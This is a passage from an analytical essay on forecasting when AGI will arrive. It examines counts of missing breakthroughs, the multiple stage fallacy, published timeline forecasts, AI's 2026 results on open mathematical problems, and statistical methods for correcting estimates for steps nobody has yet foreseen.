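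Cotra's main source, a study of image recognition, implied almost 70% a year. She lowered this to 30% because researchers can work directly on a benchmark, whereas a transformative AI might need progress on several partly separate problems. This allowance for unseen difficulty made the forecast worse. Her source had measured an easy task, and later research found that algorithmic progress is much slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, than on hard ones. Cotra did warn that she had spent less time on the 30% figure than on any other main part of the model.

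Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, had objected that some new paradigm would make the calculation obsolete. Alexander thinks none has. The nearest thing was a jump in 2024, when developers learned to let models use more computing power on each answer. If he is right, Cotra's date was too late because she had the rate wrong, not because she counted too many breakthroughs. AGI has not arrived, though, so only an input to her forecast has failed so far. Alexander also notes that the corrected model gives 2030, close to what many people now expect, but agreement between forecasts is much weaker evidence than a correct prediction.

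### Steps that people go around

Some listed steps are necessary for one approach to a problem but can be avoided by taking another. One example is a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether a single algorithm could tell, for every equation of a certain type, if it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had answered the question for whole numbers in 1970. They tried to extend that answer to fractions by looking for a particular kind of formula that would pick out the whole numbers from among the fractions, but nobody could find one. An OpenAI model solved the problem in October 2026 without such a formula (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*), though its proof depends on two other new results from the same release.

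The International Mathematical Olympiad, a very difficult contest for school pupils, is a clearer example. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard with systems that needed people to translate the problems into a formal language for checking proofs. A forecaster extending that approach would have listed automatic translation as a missing step. A year later, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard by writing proofs in ordinary language, which made the translation unnecessary.

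Alternative routes matter most in long chains. If a plan has six steps that must all succeed, each with a 50% chance, the plan has a 1.6% chance of success. If every step also has an independent alternative with a 30% chance, the chance of getting past each step rises to 65%, and the chance of getting past all six rises to 7.5%.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error of making an event seem likely by listing many ways it could happen. Twenty independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 64% chance that at least one works. If each route's true chance is 2%, the total falls to 33%, and few people can tell 2% from 5% by intuition.

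### Multiplying many stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Six 50% chances multiply to about 1.6%. By late March Trump had survived four of the stages. Silver's method then implied a 25% chance of surviving the other two, while prediction markets gave him about 75%.

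Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, used this as his main example of how to make almost anything look improbable. He blames three mistakes:

- People fail to update enough on the success of earlier stages when they estimate the later ones.
- They overlook other ways to the same result.
- They avoid extreme probabilities, so every extra stage pulls the product down.

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that Silver's sixth stage, a fight at the party convention, never had to take place because Trump already had enough delegates.

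The first mistake is the most important, and a small model shows its size. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In one, voters like the candidate and each stage has a 90% chance. In the other they don't, and each stage has a 10% chance. Before the contest starts, every stage has a 50% chance when considered alone. But the chance of surviving all six is

½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%

which is 17 times Silver's product. Surviving the first stage is good evidence of being in the first kind of world, so the chance of surviving the second is already 82%, and it soon rises to almost 90%. After four successes the chance of surviving the last two is 81%, not far from what the markets said.

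Multiplying gives the correct answer, 27%, if the forecaster uses 50%, 82%, 89% and so on. This is the main reply to Yudkowsky, and he accepts the arithmetic. But he doubts that people can arrive at these percentages, because imagining that four surprising things have happened changes their minds much less than seeing them happen. He advises against ever using the method.

That claim is too strong for the evidence he gives. Silver's forecast is a single case, and things with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. His other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that having one's body frozen would lead to revival. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, answered that each of his probabilities already assumed that the earlier stages had gone well, and that he had wanted the answer to be high. He admitted a different error in his first version, which included so many categories of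 "other" problems that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure. Kaufman thinks that listing steps protects people from the planning fallacy. He points to businesses, which routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each stage, and do better this way than by guessing the total. But those businesses have data on thousands of earlier visitors, and nobody has comparable data for AGI.

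Yudkowsky's complaint is compatible with Bar-Hillel's finding that people overestimate the probability of long chains. People who judge a chain as a whole stay too close to the high probability of a single link, while people who estimate each link and multiply can end up too low. If ten steps each have a 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60%. A cautious forecaster who gives each step 85% gets about 20%.

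### Ten steps to 2043

The best-known use of this method on AI is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an essay contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The paper estimates a 0.4% chance, based on ten steps whose probabilities each assume that the earlier steps succeed. The contest judges' own estimates for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%.

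| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGIs to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Far more chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.7% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.7% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.5% |
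| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.4% |
| No derailment by depressions | 95% | 0.4% |

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" sets a very demanding goal. AI must be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and must be in use on a large scale by 2043. An AI as intelligent as a person but expensive to run wouldn't count. The paper considers that kind of AI much more likely by 2043, and gives its own stricter goal a 41% chance of being met by 2100.

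Only the first two of the ten steps are about missing ideas. Even if both breakthroughs arrived tomorrow, the other eight steps would bring the overall probability down to 1.7%. The forecast is mostly about costs, factories and politics, so it isn't a high count of breakthroughs. It is still a good test of whether every step on a long list is necessary.

Critics doubted that they were. An AI that learned only as fast as a person could still do the job, because developers could copy what one instance had learned to all the others. Computing power and algorithms can also substitute for each other, so it makes little sense to require "enough" of each separately. And better AI would make several steps easier at once. One critic noted that a war over Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, would matter less in a world that had already built chip factories everywhere, yet the probability for war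 seemed to be based on today's factories. Sanders thought this was a great criticism and agreed that the figure might be too pessimistic. To most other points, he replied that the later probabilities already assumed success in the earlier steps and were much higher as a result.

The most damaging objection was that the list has five ways for outside events to slow AI down and none for them to speed it up. The same critic added three, such as an international race or an expensive AGI that makes key discoveries, and gave each a 5% chance of making the goal achievable again. The total rose from 0.4% to 14%. The 5% figures were only illustrative, but even 1% each would raise the total to about 3%, roughly eight times the original, so the estimate isn't robust. Sanders replied that including such events was very reasonable and led to much higher numbers, which concedes most of the argument.

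Nobody can score the forecast before 2043, but some of the evidence behind it has changed. To show how hard reliable AI is, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected 31 predictions about self-driving cars and graded 27 as too optimistic and four as undecided. They also doubted that AI would drive as well and as cheaply as people by 2043, but Waymo now sells driverless rides in several cities. They also cited walking robots that could barely shuffle across a room. In April 2025 a humanoid robot finished a half-marathon in Beijing, although it fell once and needed fresh batteries.

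AI's results in mathematics allow a rough check on the third step, to which they gave the lowest probability. Leech and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's model used very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing per solved problem in October 2026. It tried about 4,000 problems and solved 372, wholly or in part. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each success cost at most about $11,000. At their threshold of $25 an hour, that would pay for about 430 hours of a mathematician's time, or 11 working weeks, and few mathematicians expect to solve a major open problem that quickly. So AI already does at least one kind of expert work for less than the threshold. This doesn't show that a single system could do nearly all work that cheaply, and the robots and factories remain uncertain. Their estimate of 0.4% now looks hard to defend, though a sceptic could still give their goal a low probability.

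### Forecasts with scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, ran a contest with the forecasting company Hypermind to predict how well AI would do on four benchmarks by the end of June 2022.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
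| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had expected MATH scores to reach 52% in 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high, and Minerva almost reached that score three years early. But progress on altered images, the fourth row, was slower than expected, even though researchers can score that task just as automatically as mathematics answers. Bigger models helped less with this problem, and the large laboratories cared less about it.

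The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger tournament in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier questions). It scored the first results in 2025 and found that both groups had underestimated AI. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of an AI winning gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, with a median date of 2035. The experts had given 8.6%, with a median date of 2030. On the MATH benchmark, the superforecasters had given a 9.3% chance of a result as good as the one that occurred, and the experts had given 21.4%.

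The same few models set the records on most of the tests, so these misses reflect one large mistake about language models rather than several independent ones. The forecasters also submitted dates and probabilities, not lists of steps. Someone in 2022 could have correctly thought that olympiad gold was one breakthrough away, if training models to reason at length counts as one, and still have expected it in 2035. The participants were too optimistic about the tournament's climate technologies, such as cheap green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

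Surveys of AI researchers moved in the same direction. In 2022, the combined answers to AI Impacts' survey gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A year later, the date was 2047. The second survey covered more conferences and had almost four times as many respondents, so part of the shift could come from who answered. For a similar question about when machines could do every *occupation*, the combined answer was 2116, down from 2164. That is 69 years later than the answer about tasks, even though an occupation is made up of tasks. Perhaps people think of more obstacles when they consider whole jobs. The 13-year change looks less dramatic next to this 69-year difference, which is due mostly to wording.

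There has been little time to test the forecasts of newer panels, but one has already resolved. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 expert panel, the median member gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems chosen in 2000. Spread evenly over 15 years, the forecast gives a 4% chance to each year, and the proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, came in November 2026. A single early success is compatible with 60% by 2040, but it is the same kind of surprise as the olympiad result, which this panel already knew about.

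### Open problems in mathematics

High-school mathematics was still hard for AI systems in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. A website that tracks the problems Paul Erdős left behind gives a sense of the normal pace of progress at that time. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them changed from open to solved, or five to six a month (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier without anyone noticing.

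On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Leech and colleagues report that 63% are complete solutions and another 27% settle special cases. djbinder (2026) recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal models. djbinder counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems as resolved, all within six months, which is 16 times the pace of the previous record of four in a year.

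Either these problems needed fewer new ideas than mathematicians thought, or the ideas came faster. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) leaned towards the first explanation. It sorted the results up to then into counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove and new uses of known techniques. Counterexamples can't explain the later results, since they make up only 21% of OpenAI's October results. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples were a smaller share of AI's results than of human ones.

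The point about known techniques has held up better. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a trick from his own papers, replacing one kind of geometric object with another, that turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two almost unrelated problems. Another result in the release proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that Tim Santens, in the same collection, says he had considered "complete science fiction". Leech and colleagues note that the paper on this result describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Anyone who had listed "a fundamentally new theory" as the missing step for problems like these would have overcounted, because the parts were already in the literature and nobody had combined them.

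Other proofs do seem to contain new ideas. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that all 372 papers have "clever new ideas". One of the proofs is of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem that concerns which tasks are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the AI invented a completely new construction to prove it. In that case, the mathematicians could have been right about how many new ideas were needed and wrong only about when the proof would come.

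Both things probably happened, and the boundary between them depends on whether an unexpected combination of old tricks counts as a new idea. OpenAI's model solved about one in eleven of the problems it tried, typically with about three hours of computing each. This is some evidence that most open problems need more than new combinations of old tricks, because otherwise a model this good at combining them should have solved more. But the problems it did solve were much closer to a solution than decades of failure had suggested. Those failures had looked like evidence of a missing theory, when sometimes the only obstacle was that no single person knew both of the right techniques and had time to try them together.

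### Where lists run long

Fast, safe feedback is the clearest difference between mathematics and the fields where forecasts were too early. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explain that DeepMind's AlphaZero could play 44 million games against itself in nine hours, nearly 1,400 a second, because a computer can both make the moves and determine who won. A self-driving car learns partly on real roads, at the speed of traffic, and its worst mistakes injure people. When feedback is fast and safe, computing power can replace good ideas, because a system can try a huge number of mediocre ones. Such feedback isn't enough by itself, as the altered images in Steinhardt's contest show.

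The goal also has to stay the same. A proof is finished when it is correct, whereas a fusion machine that produces energy is still a long way from a working power plant. It helps, too, if the necessary knowledge is already in writing. Mathematicians had published most of what the October proofs needed, but nobody has written down how an experienced manager deals with an unreliable supplier.

A list of breakthroughs needed for AGI is therefore likely to be too long in some places and too short in others. Better long-term reasoning about code or proofs resembles the MATH case, and some of these problems may be solved without the breakthrough the forecaster expected. Physical skill and work with slow, ambiguous results resemble driving and fusion, where solving the listed problems revealed new ones. Lengthening or shortening the whole list by the same proportion will improve some parts and make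 others worse.

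## Ways to correct an estimate for steps not yet seen

A forecaster who knows that lists of missing breakthroughs are often incomplete still has to decide how much to change the estimate. Kahneman and Tversky warned that errors of judgement, like optical illusions, stay convincing even to people who fully understand them. The methods below therefore replace part of the forecaster's judgement with a procedure. To make the methods easier to compare, most of the examples start from the earlier forecast of two listed breakthroughs at a rate of one every three years, which gives a mean wait of six years.

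### A personal correction factor

Forecasters who have kept their old lists of needed breakthroughs can measure their own error. For each goal since reached, they divide the number of breakthroughs it took by the number they originally listed.

| Goal | Listed | Needed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 3.0 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| D | 3 | 6 | 2.0 |

The geometric mean is the right average for ratios, because listing half as many steps as needed and listing twice as many should cancel out. Here it is (2.5 × 3 × 1.25 × 2)^(1/4), or about 2.1.

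Four cases are few, so the forecaster should move this figure some way back towards 1, which would mean no bias. The calculation is easier with logarithms. The four log ratios average 0.73, with a standard error of 0.19. Suppose that before looking at the record the forecaster expected no bias, give or take a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale. The record then gets a weight of

0.5² / (0.5² + 0.19²) ≈ 0.87

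and the corrected log ratio is 0.87 × 0.73 ≈ 0.64, which gives a correction factor of about 1.9. A list of two becomes 3.8 steps, and the mean wait goes from six years to 11.4.

The spread of the past ratios matters as much as their average. If the next goal varies as much as the first four did, there is an 80% chance that its ratio will fall between about 1.1 and 3.2, so a goal with two listed steps could take anywhere from two to six or seven.

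The same record also supports adding a fixed number of steps instead of multiplying. The goals needed 3, 2, 1 and 3 more steps than the forecaster had listed, an average of 2.25, and the forecaster missed the fewest steps on the longest list. Adding 2.25 to a list of two gives 4.25, close to the 3.8 from multiplying. For a list of six, adding gives about eight steps and multiplying gives more than eleven, and four goals are too few to show which method is right.

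A more serious problem is that unfinished goals have no final count. Suppose the forecaster once listed two steps for a fifth goal, and researchers have since made six breakthroughs without reaching it. The goal needs at least seven, so its ratio is at least 3.5. Leaving it out keeps the geometric mean at 2.1, while entering it as exactly 3.5 raises the mean to 2.3, which is still too low. Statisticians call such a case censored and enter it as "at least 3.5". Goals with few hidden steps tend to finish first, so a forecaster's record will look too good until the hard goals are finished. The goal most relevant to an AGI forecaster is among those still unfinished.

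The method also needs dated lists and, as with any comparison of step counts, one rule for what counts as a step.

### Borrowing other people's record

Forecasters without a record of their own can use a reference class. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned Kahneman and Tversky's outside view into three steps. Planners choose a class of similar past projects, find the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project in that distribution. The class must contain enough projects for meaningful statistics but be narrow enough for a fair comparison.

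Flyvbjerg used 172 completed British road projects to estimate how much planners should add to their cost estimates. A planner who accepts an even chance of going over budget should add 15%, and one who accepts only a 20% chance should add 32%. For rail the figures are 40% and 57%. The correction grows with how sure the planner wants to be, so an AI forecaster likewise needs a larger correction for the date by which AGI is 80% likely than for the median date.

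Flyvbjerg also describes the method as pulling the forecaster's best guess towards the average of the class. In its simplest form, with x for the guess, m for the average outcome and ρ for the correlation between past guesses and outcomes, the corrected estimate is

m + ρ(x − m)

This works for guesses that are too extreme, but it removes only part of an optimism that everyone shares. For Buehler and colleagues' thesis students, the formula turns the average prediction of 33.9 days into 55.5 + 0.77 × (33.9 − 55.5), or 38.9 days, still more than two weeks short of the 55.5 days they took on average. To remove the shared optimism, the formula has to compare each guess with the average guess instead of the average outcome. If guesses and outcomes vary by similar amounts, the estimate for a student who predicts x days is 55.5 + 0.77 × (x − 33.9), so a student who predicts 40 days should expect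 to take about 60.

That version needs past predictions as well as past outcomes. For AGI, the ideal class would be research goals that experts once thought were one or two ideas away, along with the experts' lists of the missing ideas. Existing collections, such as Armstrong and Sotala's, mostly record dates. The choice of class also largely determines the estimate, because fusion suggests decades of delay and the mathematics of 2026 suggests almost none. Flyvbjerg thinks the outside view helps most with projects that are new to the people planning them but use familiar technology. He admits that good precedents are harder to find for new technologies; AGI is an extreme case of this problem.

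Forecasters can also undo the correction when they decide where their own project falls within the reference class. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns that optimism can return if planners judge their project less risky than the others without objective evidence. Having AI agents might count as such evidence, but a forecaster who cites them should be able to say how much they have sped up the discovery of new methods, not only how impressive they are.

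These corrections assume that the forecaster wants to be accurate. Flyvbjerg expects the method to do little good when a low estimate helps to win funding, unless someone also penalises misleading forecasts.

### Imagining the failure in advance

A forecaster can also look for the missing steps directly. One way is to unpack the task by breaking each listed item into parts until it is clear what somebody would have to build. "Continual learning" might become methods for storing new knowledge, avoiding overwriting old knowledge, and deciding what to keep. Some of these parts may already exist, and others may need a new idea.

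Another way is the *premortem*, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised. Each participant imagines that the project has already failed and writes down why, alone, before the group discusses it. For AGI, they could imagine that it is 2040, that both listed breakthroughs arrived years ago, and that AI still can't do most jobs. They then separate reasons that may point to a step missing from the list, such as "Models still needed far too many examples", from delays, such as "Nobody could build enough power stations", which belong in the estimate of pace.

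Next, they estimate how likely each candidate is to be a real hidden step. Suppose there are four, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 30% and 20%. These add 1.2 expected steps to the two already listed, which raises the total to 3.2 and the mean wait to 9.6 years. If the four are independent, there is a 24% chance that none of them is needed. The chance of reaching AGI within five years falls from 50% to 24%.

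A premortem is limited by what people can imagine. In 2010, participants might have named the problem "computers will not understand context", but they would be unlikely to have named attention, the mechanism that later dealt with much of it. So the method works best for finding steps that somebody could already have listed, like the ignition system in the fault-tree experiment.

It can also overcorrect. If forecasters overestimate hidden steps by as much as the doctors did when their four probabilities added up to 164%, the 1.2 expected steps above should be about 0.7. Several candidates may also be the same missing idea under different names. A sensible check is to imagine that AGI arrived in 2029 and explain which listed step turned out to be unnecessary.

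### An allowance for unknown steps

Because a premortem can't find everything, a forecaster may also add an explicit allowance for steps nobody can name, as *AI 2027* did. One way to choose its size is to use the earlier formula for the expected number of hidden steps, (1 − p)(a + k)/(b + p). With the values used there, a forecaster who has listed two steps would add two more.

The way a forecaster allows for unseen steps strongly affects the near-term probabilities. Adding a flat six years to every possible outcome raises the mean wait to 12 years, just as adding two expected hidden steps does. But with the flat delay, the chance of AGI within five years is zero instead of the 18% calculated earlier, because every outcome now takes at least six years. A flat delay is reasonable only for something that will certainly take that long, such as building a factory.

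The allowance should also shrink as researchers discover steps that were not on the list. If they find that physical reasoning needs a separate breakthrough, the list grows from two to three, and the allowance should usually fall from two to about one. A forecaster who keeps the full allowance after every discovery is assuming each time that as many unforeseen steps remain as before, which may be true but needs evidence.

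If the allowance for unseen steps was about right, new information should move the forecast date earlier about as often as later. A long series of revisions in one direction suggests that the allowance was too small or too large. Barnett made this criticism of Erdil's steadily shortening timelines.

Without old lists to estimate p from, the allowance is a guess. Writing the guess down is still useful, because leaving it out amounts to an allowance of zero.

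### Watching how fast new obstacles appear

The steps that people have already found contain some information about those they haven't. Software engineers use this to estimate how many faults remain in a program. In the Jelinski–Moranda model, as *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) describes it, a program starts with N faults and testers find the i-th one at the rate

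λᵢ = φ(N − (i − 1))

where φ is how easily they find any single fault. The fewer faults remain, the more slowly new ones turn up. The closely related Goel–Okumoto model treats the total as an expected number, and *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) calls the two mathematically equivalent. In that model, the expected number of faults found by time t is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

where a is the eventual total and b is the speed of discovery, so ae^(−bt) faults remain.

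Suppose AI researchers had recorded each new obstacle they discovered to some goal, and found eight in the first five years, five in the next five and three in the five after that. A Goel–Okumoto curve fitted to the first two periods predicts 3.1 for the third, close to the actual three, and an eventual total of about 21. The researchers have found 16, so about five remain.

But other curves also fit, including some from models in which faults never run out because repairs introduce new ones. One of these, a logarithmic curve, matches the same first two periods, predicts 3.6 obstacles in the third and 2.9 in the fourth, and never levels off. Mičko, Chren and Rossi (2022), in *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software*, fitted nine models to almost 384,000 defects from 88 projects. On average, the Goel–Okumoto model explained 93.5% of the variation and the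 logarithmic model 93.1%. When both curves fit this well, we can't tell from the data whether the list of obstacles will ever end.

Forecasters first need to check whether discoveries are slowing, because Mičko and colleagues explain that the models may give no reasonable answer if they aren't. They also list assumptions that often fail in software, and these would fail in AI research too. For example, the basic models assume that fixing one fault never creates another and that nobody adds new code during testing. When AI researchers change their methods, they are in effect adding new code. The Jelinski–Moranda model also assumes that all faults are equally easy to find. If researchers notice the easy obstacles first, discoveries will slow down while many hard ones remain, and the model will underestimate the total.

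A pause in finding new obstacles can also mean that research is stuck. Testers can usually keep testing after they find a fault, but researchers can't find out what is wrong with AI systems that have good memory until someone makes progress on memory. Counting new obstacles per breakthrough would be better than counting them per year.

Ecologists have a related method for estimating how many species they have not yet seen. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied it to software testing, where a new behaviour of the program takes the place of a new species. Two formulas do most of the work. If n is the number of observations, f₁ the number of species seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice, then

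chance that the next observation is a new species ≈ f₁ / n

number of unseen species ≈ f₁² / (2f₂)

Alan Turing developed the Good–Turing estimator while breaking Enigma codes. The Chao1 estimator generally gives a lower bound on the total number of species. Both rely on the idea that the rare species in a sample provide the most information about the species nobody has seen.

To use these formulas on AGI, one could ask ten experts separately to list the missing breakthroughs. Suppose the lists have 30 entries in total and name 12 different steps, with six steps on only one list and three on exactly two. The chance that the next entry is a new step is then about 6/30, or 20%, and about 6²/(2 × 3) = 6 steps are still unnamed. If all ten experts had given the same three steps, the formulas would suggest that the list was complete.

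Ten experts can agree and all be wrong. Böhme stresses that the estimates cover only what the search could have found, as a net can't catch animals smaller than its mesh. Here, six estimates how many more steps would appear if one asked many more experts of the same kind, so it leaves out every idea that none of them could think of. Experts also read the same papers, so their lists are not independent. And a step that only one person names may be a mistake, which would make the estimate too high.

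Böhme's formulas also assume that the chances of finding each species stay roughly the same during the search, but researchers look where they have recently had success. In his tests, which ran on six programs for a total of 6,000 hours, the estimates were still reasonable when the search adapted in this way, and they improved as it continued. As a rule of thumb, ecologists avoid extrapolating to more than twice the size of the existing sample. If research effort doubles every three years, the next three years will contain about as much work as the whole past, so the rule would allow a forecast only about three years ahead.

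### Leaving the steps uncounted

A forecaster who doesn't trust any count of the remaining steps can make a forecast without one. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956 and afterwards learned only how much effort had gone into AI each year and that nobody had built AGI yet. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

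He started from Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of an event when that chance is constant but unknown. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(n + 2). With one attempt a year from 1956 to 2020, n is 64, so the chance for 2021 is 1/66. Over the 16 years to the end of 2036, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 65/81, or about 20%.

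Davidson rejected this figure because Laplace's rule gives the first attempt a 50% chance. It would have told the people at Dartmouth to expect AGI within ten years with a probability of 91%. He therefore used a more general rule, in which the chance of success in the next year is

E(p) = 1 / (N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the chance of AGI in the first year of research, and the higher v is, the less each failure lowers the estimate. Laplace's rule is the case with N = 2 and v = 1. When v is 1, the chance that T more years pass without AGI is (N + n − 1)/(N + n + T − 1).

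He chose 1/300 for the first year after looking at how often ambitious research fields reach their goals, how often technology transforms society and how long famous mathematical conjectures stay open. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak. Starting from 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1 − 363/379, or 4%. Measuring effort by researchers' work instead of calendar years gives 8%, and measuring it by computing power gives about 15%. He weighed these estimates, allowed some probability that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

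This method can also treat AGI as several steps. Davidson tested versions in which AGI has several independent parts, each with its own unknown difficulty, and kept the chance of success in the first hundred years the same. The estimate based on calendar years rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two parts and 6.9% with a hundred. If AGI needs many parts, success was unlikely in the early decades, so failure in those decades is weaker evidence against it. But the estimate rises only because the model assumes nothing about how many parts are already finished. Someone who believes that several are still missing has to lower the probability, which again requires counting the remaining steps.

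The 8% now looks too low as a forecast, though AGI by Davidson's definition had not arrived by December 2026. Updating the calendar-year version for its absence lowers the chance by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.6%. Davidson had calculated that his central figure would fall to 4.6% if no AGI arrived by 2025. However, 80,000 Hours says that many experts who doubted short timelines in late 2025 were predicting by early 2026 that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) was imminent.

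The two can differ this much because the formula doesn't include what AI systems can do. Davidson acknowledged this and offered the 8% as a starting point to which people should add other evidence. Moving from 4.6% to 50% would require evidence about 20 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. The results of 2026 may well be that strong, but whether someone thinks so depends on how much they think we can infer about everything else from mathematics and coding.

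In one of Davidson's reference classes, mathematicians had been solving about 1 in 170 notable conjectures a year. At that rate, about 0.3 of any 100 would be solved in six months, but djbinder counted 32. The two samples contain different problems, and Davidson considered this class the least informative of his four. Still, the difference shows that assuming a constant yearly chance can be badly wrong once AI does the research.

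### Correcting the correction

In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed Hofstadter's law, which is that everything takes longer than you expect, even if you allow for Hofstadter's law. It describes how hard it is to correct one's own estimates. He was writing about computer chess, where people had predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, and ten years later still thought it was more than ten years away.

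Taken literally, the law makes every finite estimate too short, even one that allows for it. The law is a joke, but it raises the practical question of whether a forecaster should correct an estimate again when the corrected one is probably still too low.

That depends on what the next correction applies to. In the table, one forecaster multiplies the whole total by 1.9 each time. Another corrects only for the newly added steps, assuming that each batch requires half as many more, so a list of two steps grows by one step, then by half a step, and so on.

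| Round of correction | Whole total times 1.9 | Half of the latest addition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| First | 3.8 | 3 |
| Second | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| Third | 13.7 | 3.75 |
| Fourth | 26.1 | 3.875 |
| Limit | none | 4 |

Repeatedly multiplying the total by any factor above one makes the estimate grow without limit, while repeatedly adding a fixed fraction of the latest addition makes it converge if the fraction is below one. A correction factor based on final counts needs no second round. The four goals in the example needed 5, 3, 5 and 6 steps in all, including steps that appeared only after researchers had solved others, so the factor of 1.9 already accounts for those later steps.

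Hofstadter's law can still come true if the correction changes the forecaster's behaviour. Suppose a team's estimates are too short by a factor of two and its manager starts doubling them. If the team notices and halves its estimates, the final figure is as wrong as before. If the manager then multiplies by four and the team divides its original estimates by four, the forecast still doesn't improve, and the factor keeps growing as long as both sides continue. If the team cancels out only half of each increase (on the log scale), the remaining error halves each time. A forecaster working alone can also cancel out the correction, for example by leaving doubtful steps off the list on the assumption that the factor already covers them. To avoid this, the forecaster should finish the list before looking at the factor.

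Learning from one completed forecast after another works better. Weather forecasters face a similar problem when a model is always slightly too warm. They can average its errors against observations, subtract that average and run the model again. Bach (2026) proved in *Analysis increments for model bias diagnosis and correction* that, for a simple type of model with a constant bias, repeating this shrinks the bias visible in the observations towards zero. Any bias that isn't visible in the observations remains, and for linear models no method can find it from those observations alone. By some measures, a single round can make the error larger before later rounds reduce it.

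An AI forecaster who checks lists of expected steps against completed goals has a similar problem. The record can reveal a habit of missing half the steps in ordinary research, but if AGI has more unforeseen steps than other goals do, the record won't show it. Bach also found that biased observations distort the correction, because the method can't distinguish errors in the model from errors in the measurements. Similarly, if a historian divided past work into too many steps, the forecaster would correct for steps that were never missing.

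The forecaster must also choose how strongly to react to each new result. Suppose they correct a fraction g of the latest error each time, on the log scale. Without noise, each round multiplies the error by (1 − g), so the error shrinks toward zero if g is between zero and two and grows if g is greater than two. With g = 2.5, a forecaster whose dates were too short by a factor of two would next be too long by a factor of 2.8, and then too short by a factor of 4.8. Few people overreact that much. A more common mistake is to set the factor from the latest project alone (g = 1), which makes it follow the noise. With the spread in the example, such a forecaster's typical error on the log scale would be 0.53, compared with 0.42 for someone who averages four projects.

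A forecaster who invents a new adjustment to explain every past miss will fit the past perfectly but forecast poorly. *Recursive bias estimation for multivariate regression smoothers* (2011) describes a similar problem in curve fitting, where a procedure repeatedly estimates the bias of a smooth curve and corrects it. A few rounds can improve predictions a lot, but after too many the curve passes through every data point, including the noise. For some types of curve, the procedure fails altogether.

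No correction can be guaranteed to work for every goal. *Mathematical Limits to Software Estimation* applies results about algorithmic complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given output) to software projects, and concludes that no estimator can give a correct bound on the complexity of every program. A correction can still be much better than none if it is right on average and its range reflects the real uncertainty.

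### Counting the same error twice

A forecaster who uses several of these methods should average their results, because they all estimate the same total. For the list of two steps, the personal factor gave 3.8, the premortem 3.2 and the allowance for unknown steps 4, for an average of about 3.7. Applying the three increases one after another would give 2 × 1.9 × 1.6 × 2, or about 12 steps, and a wait of 36 years instead of 11.

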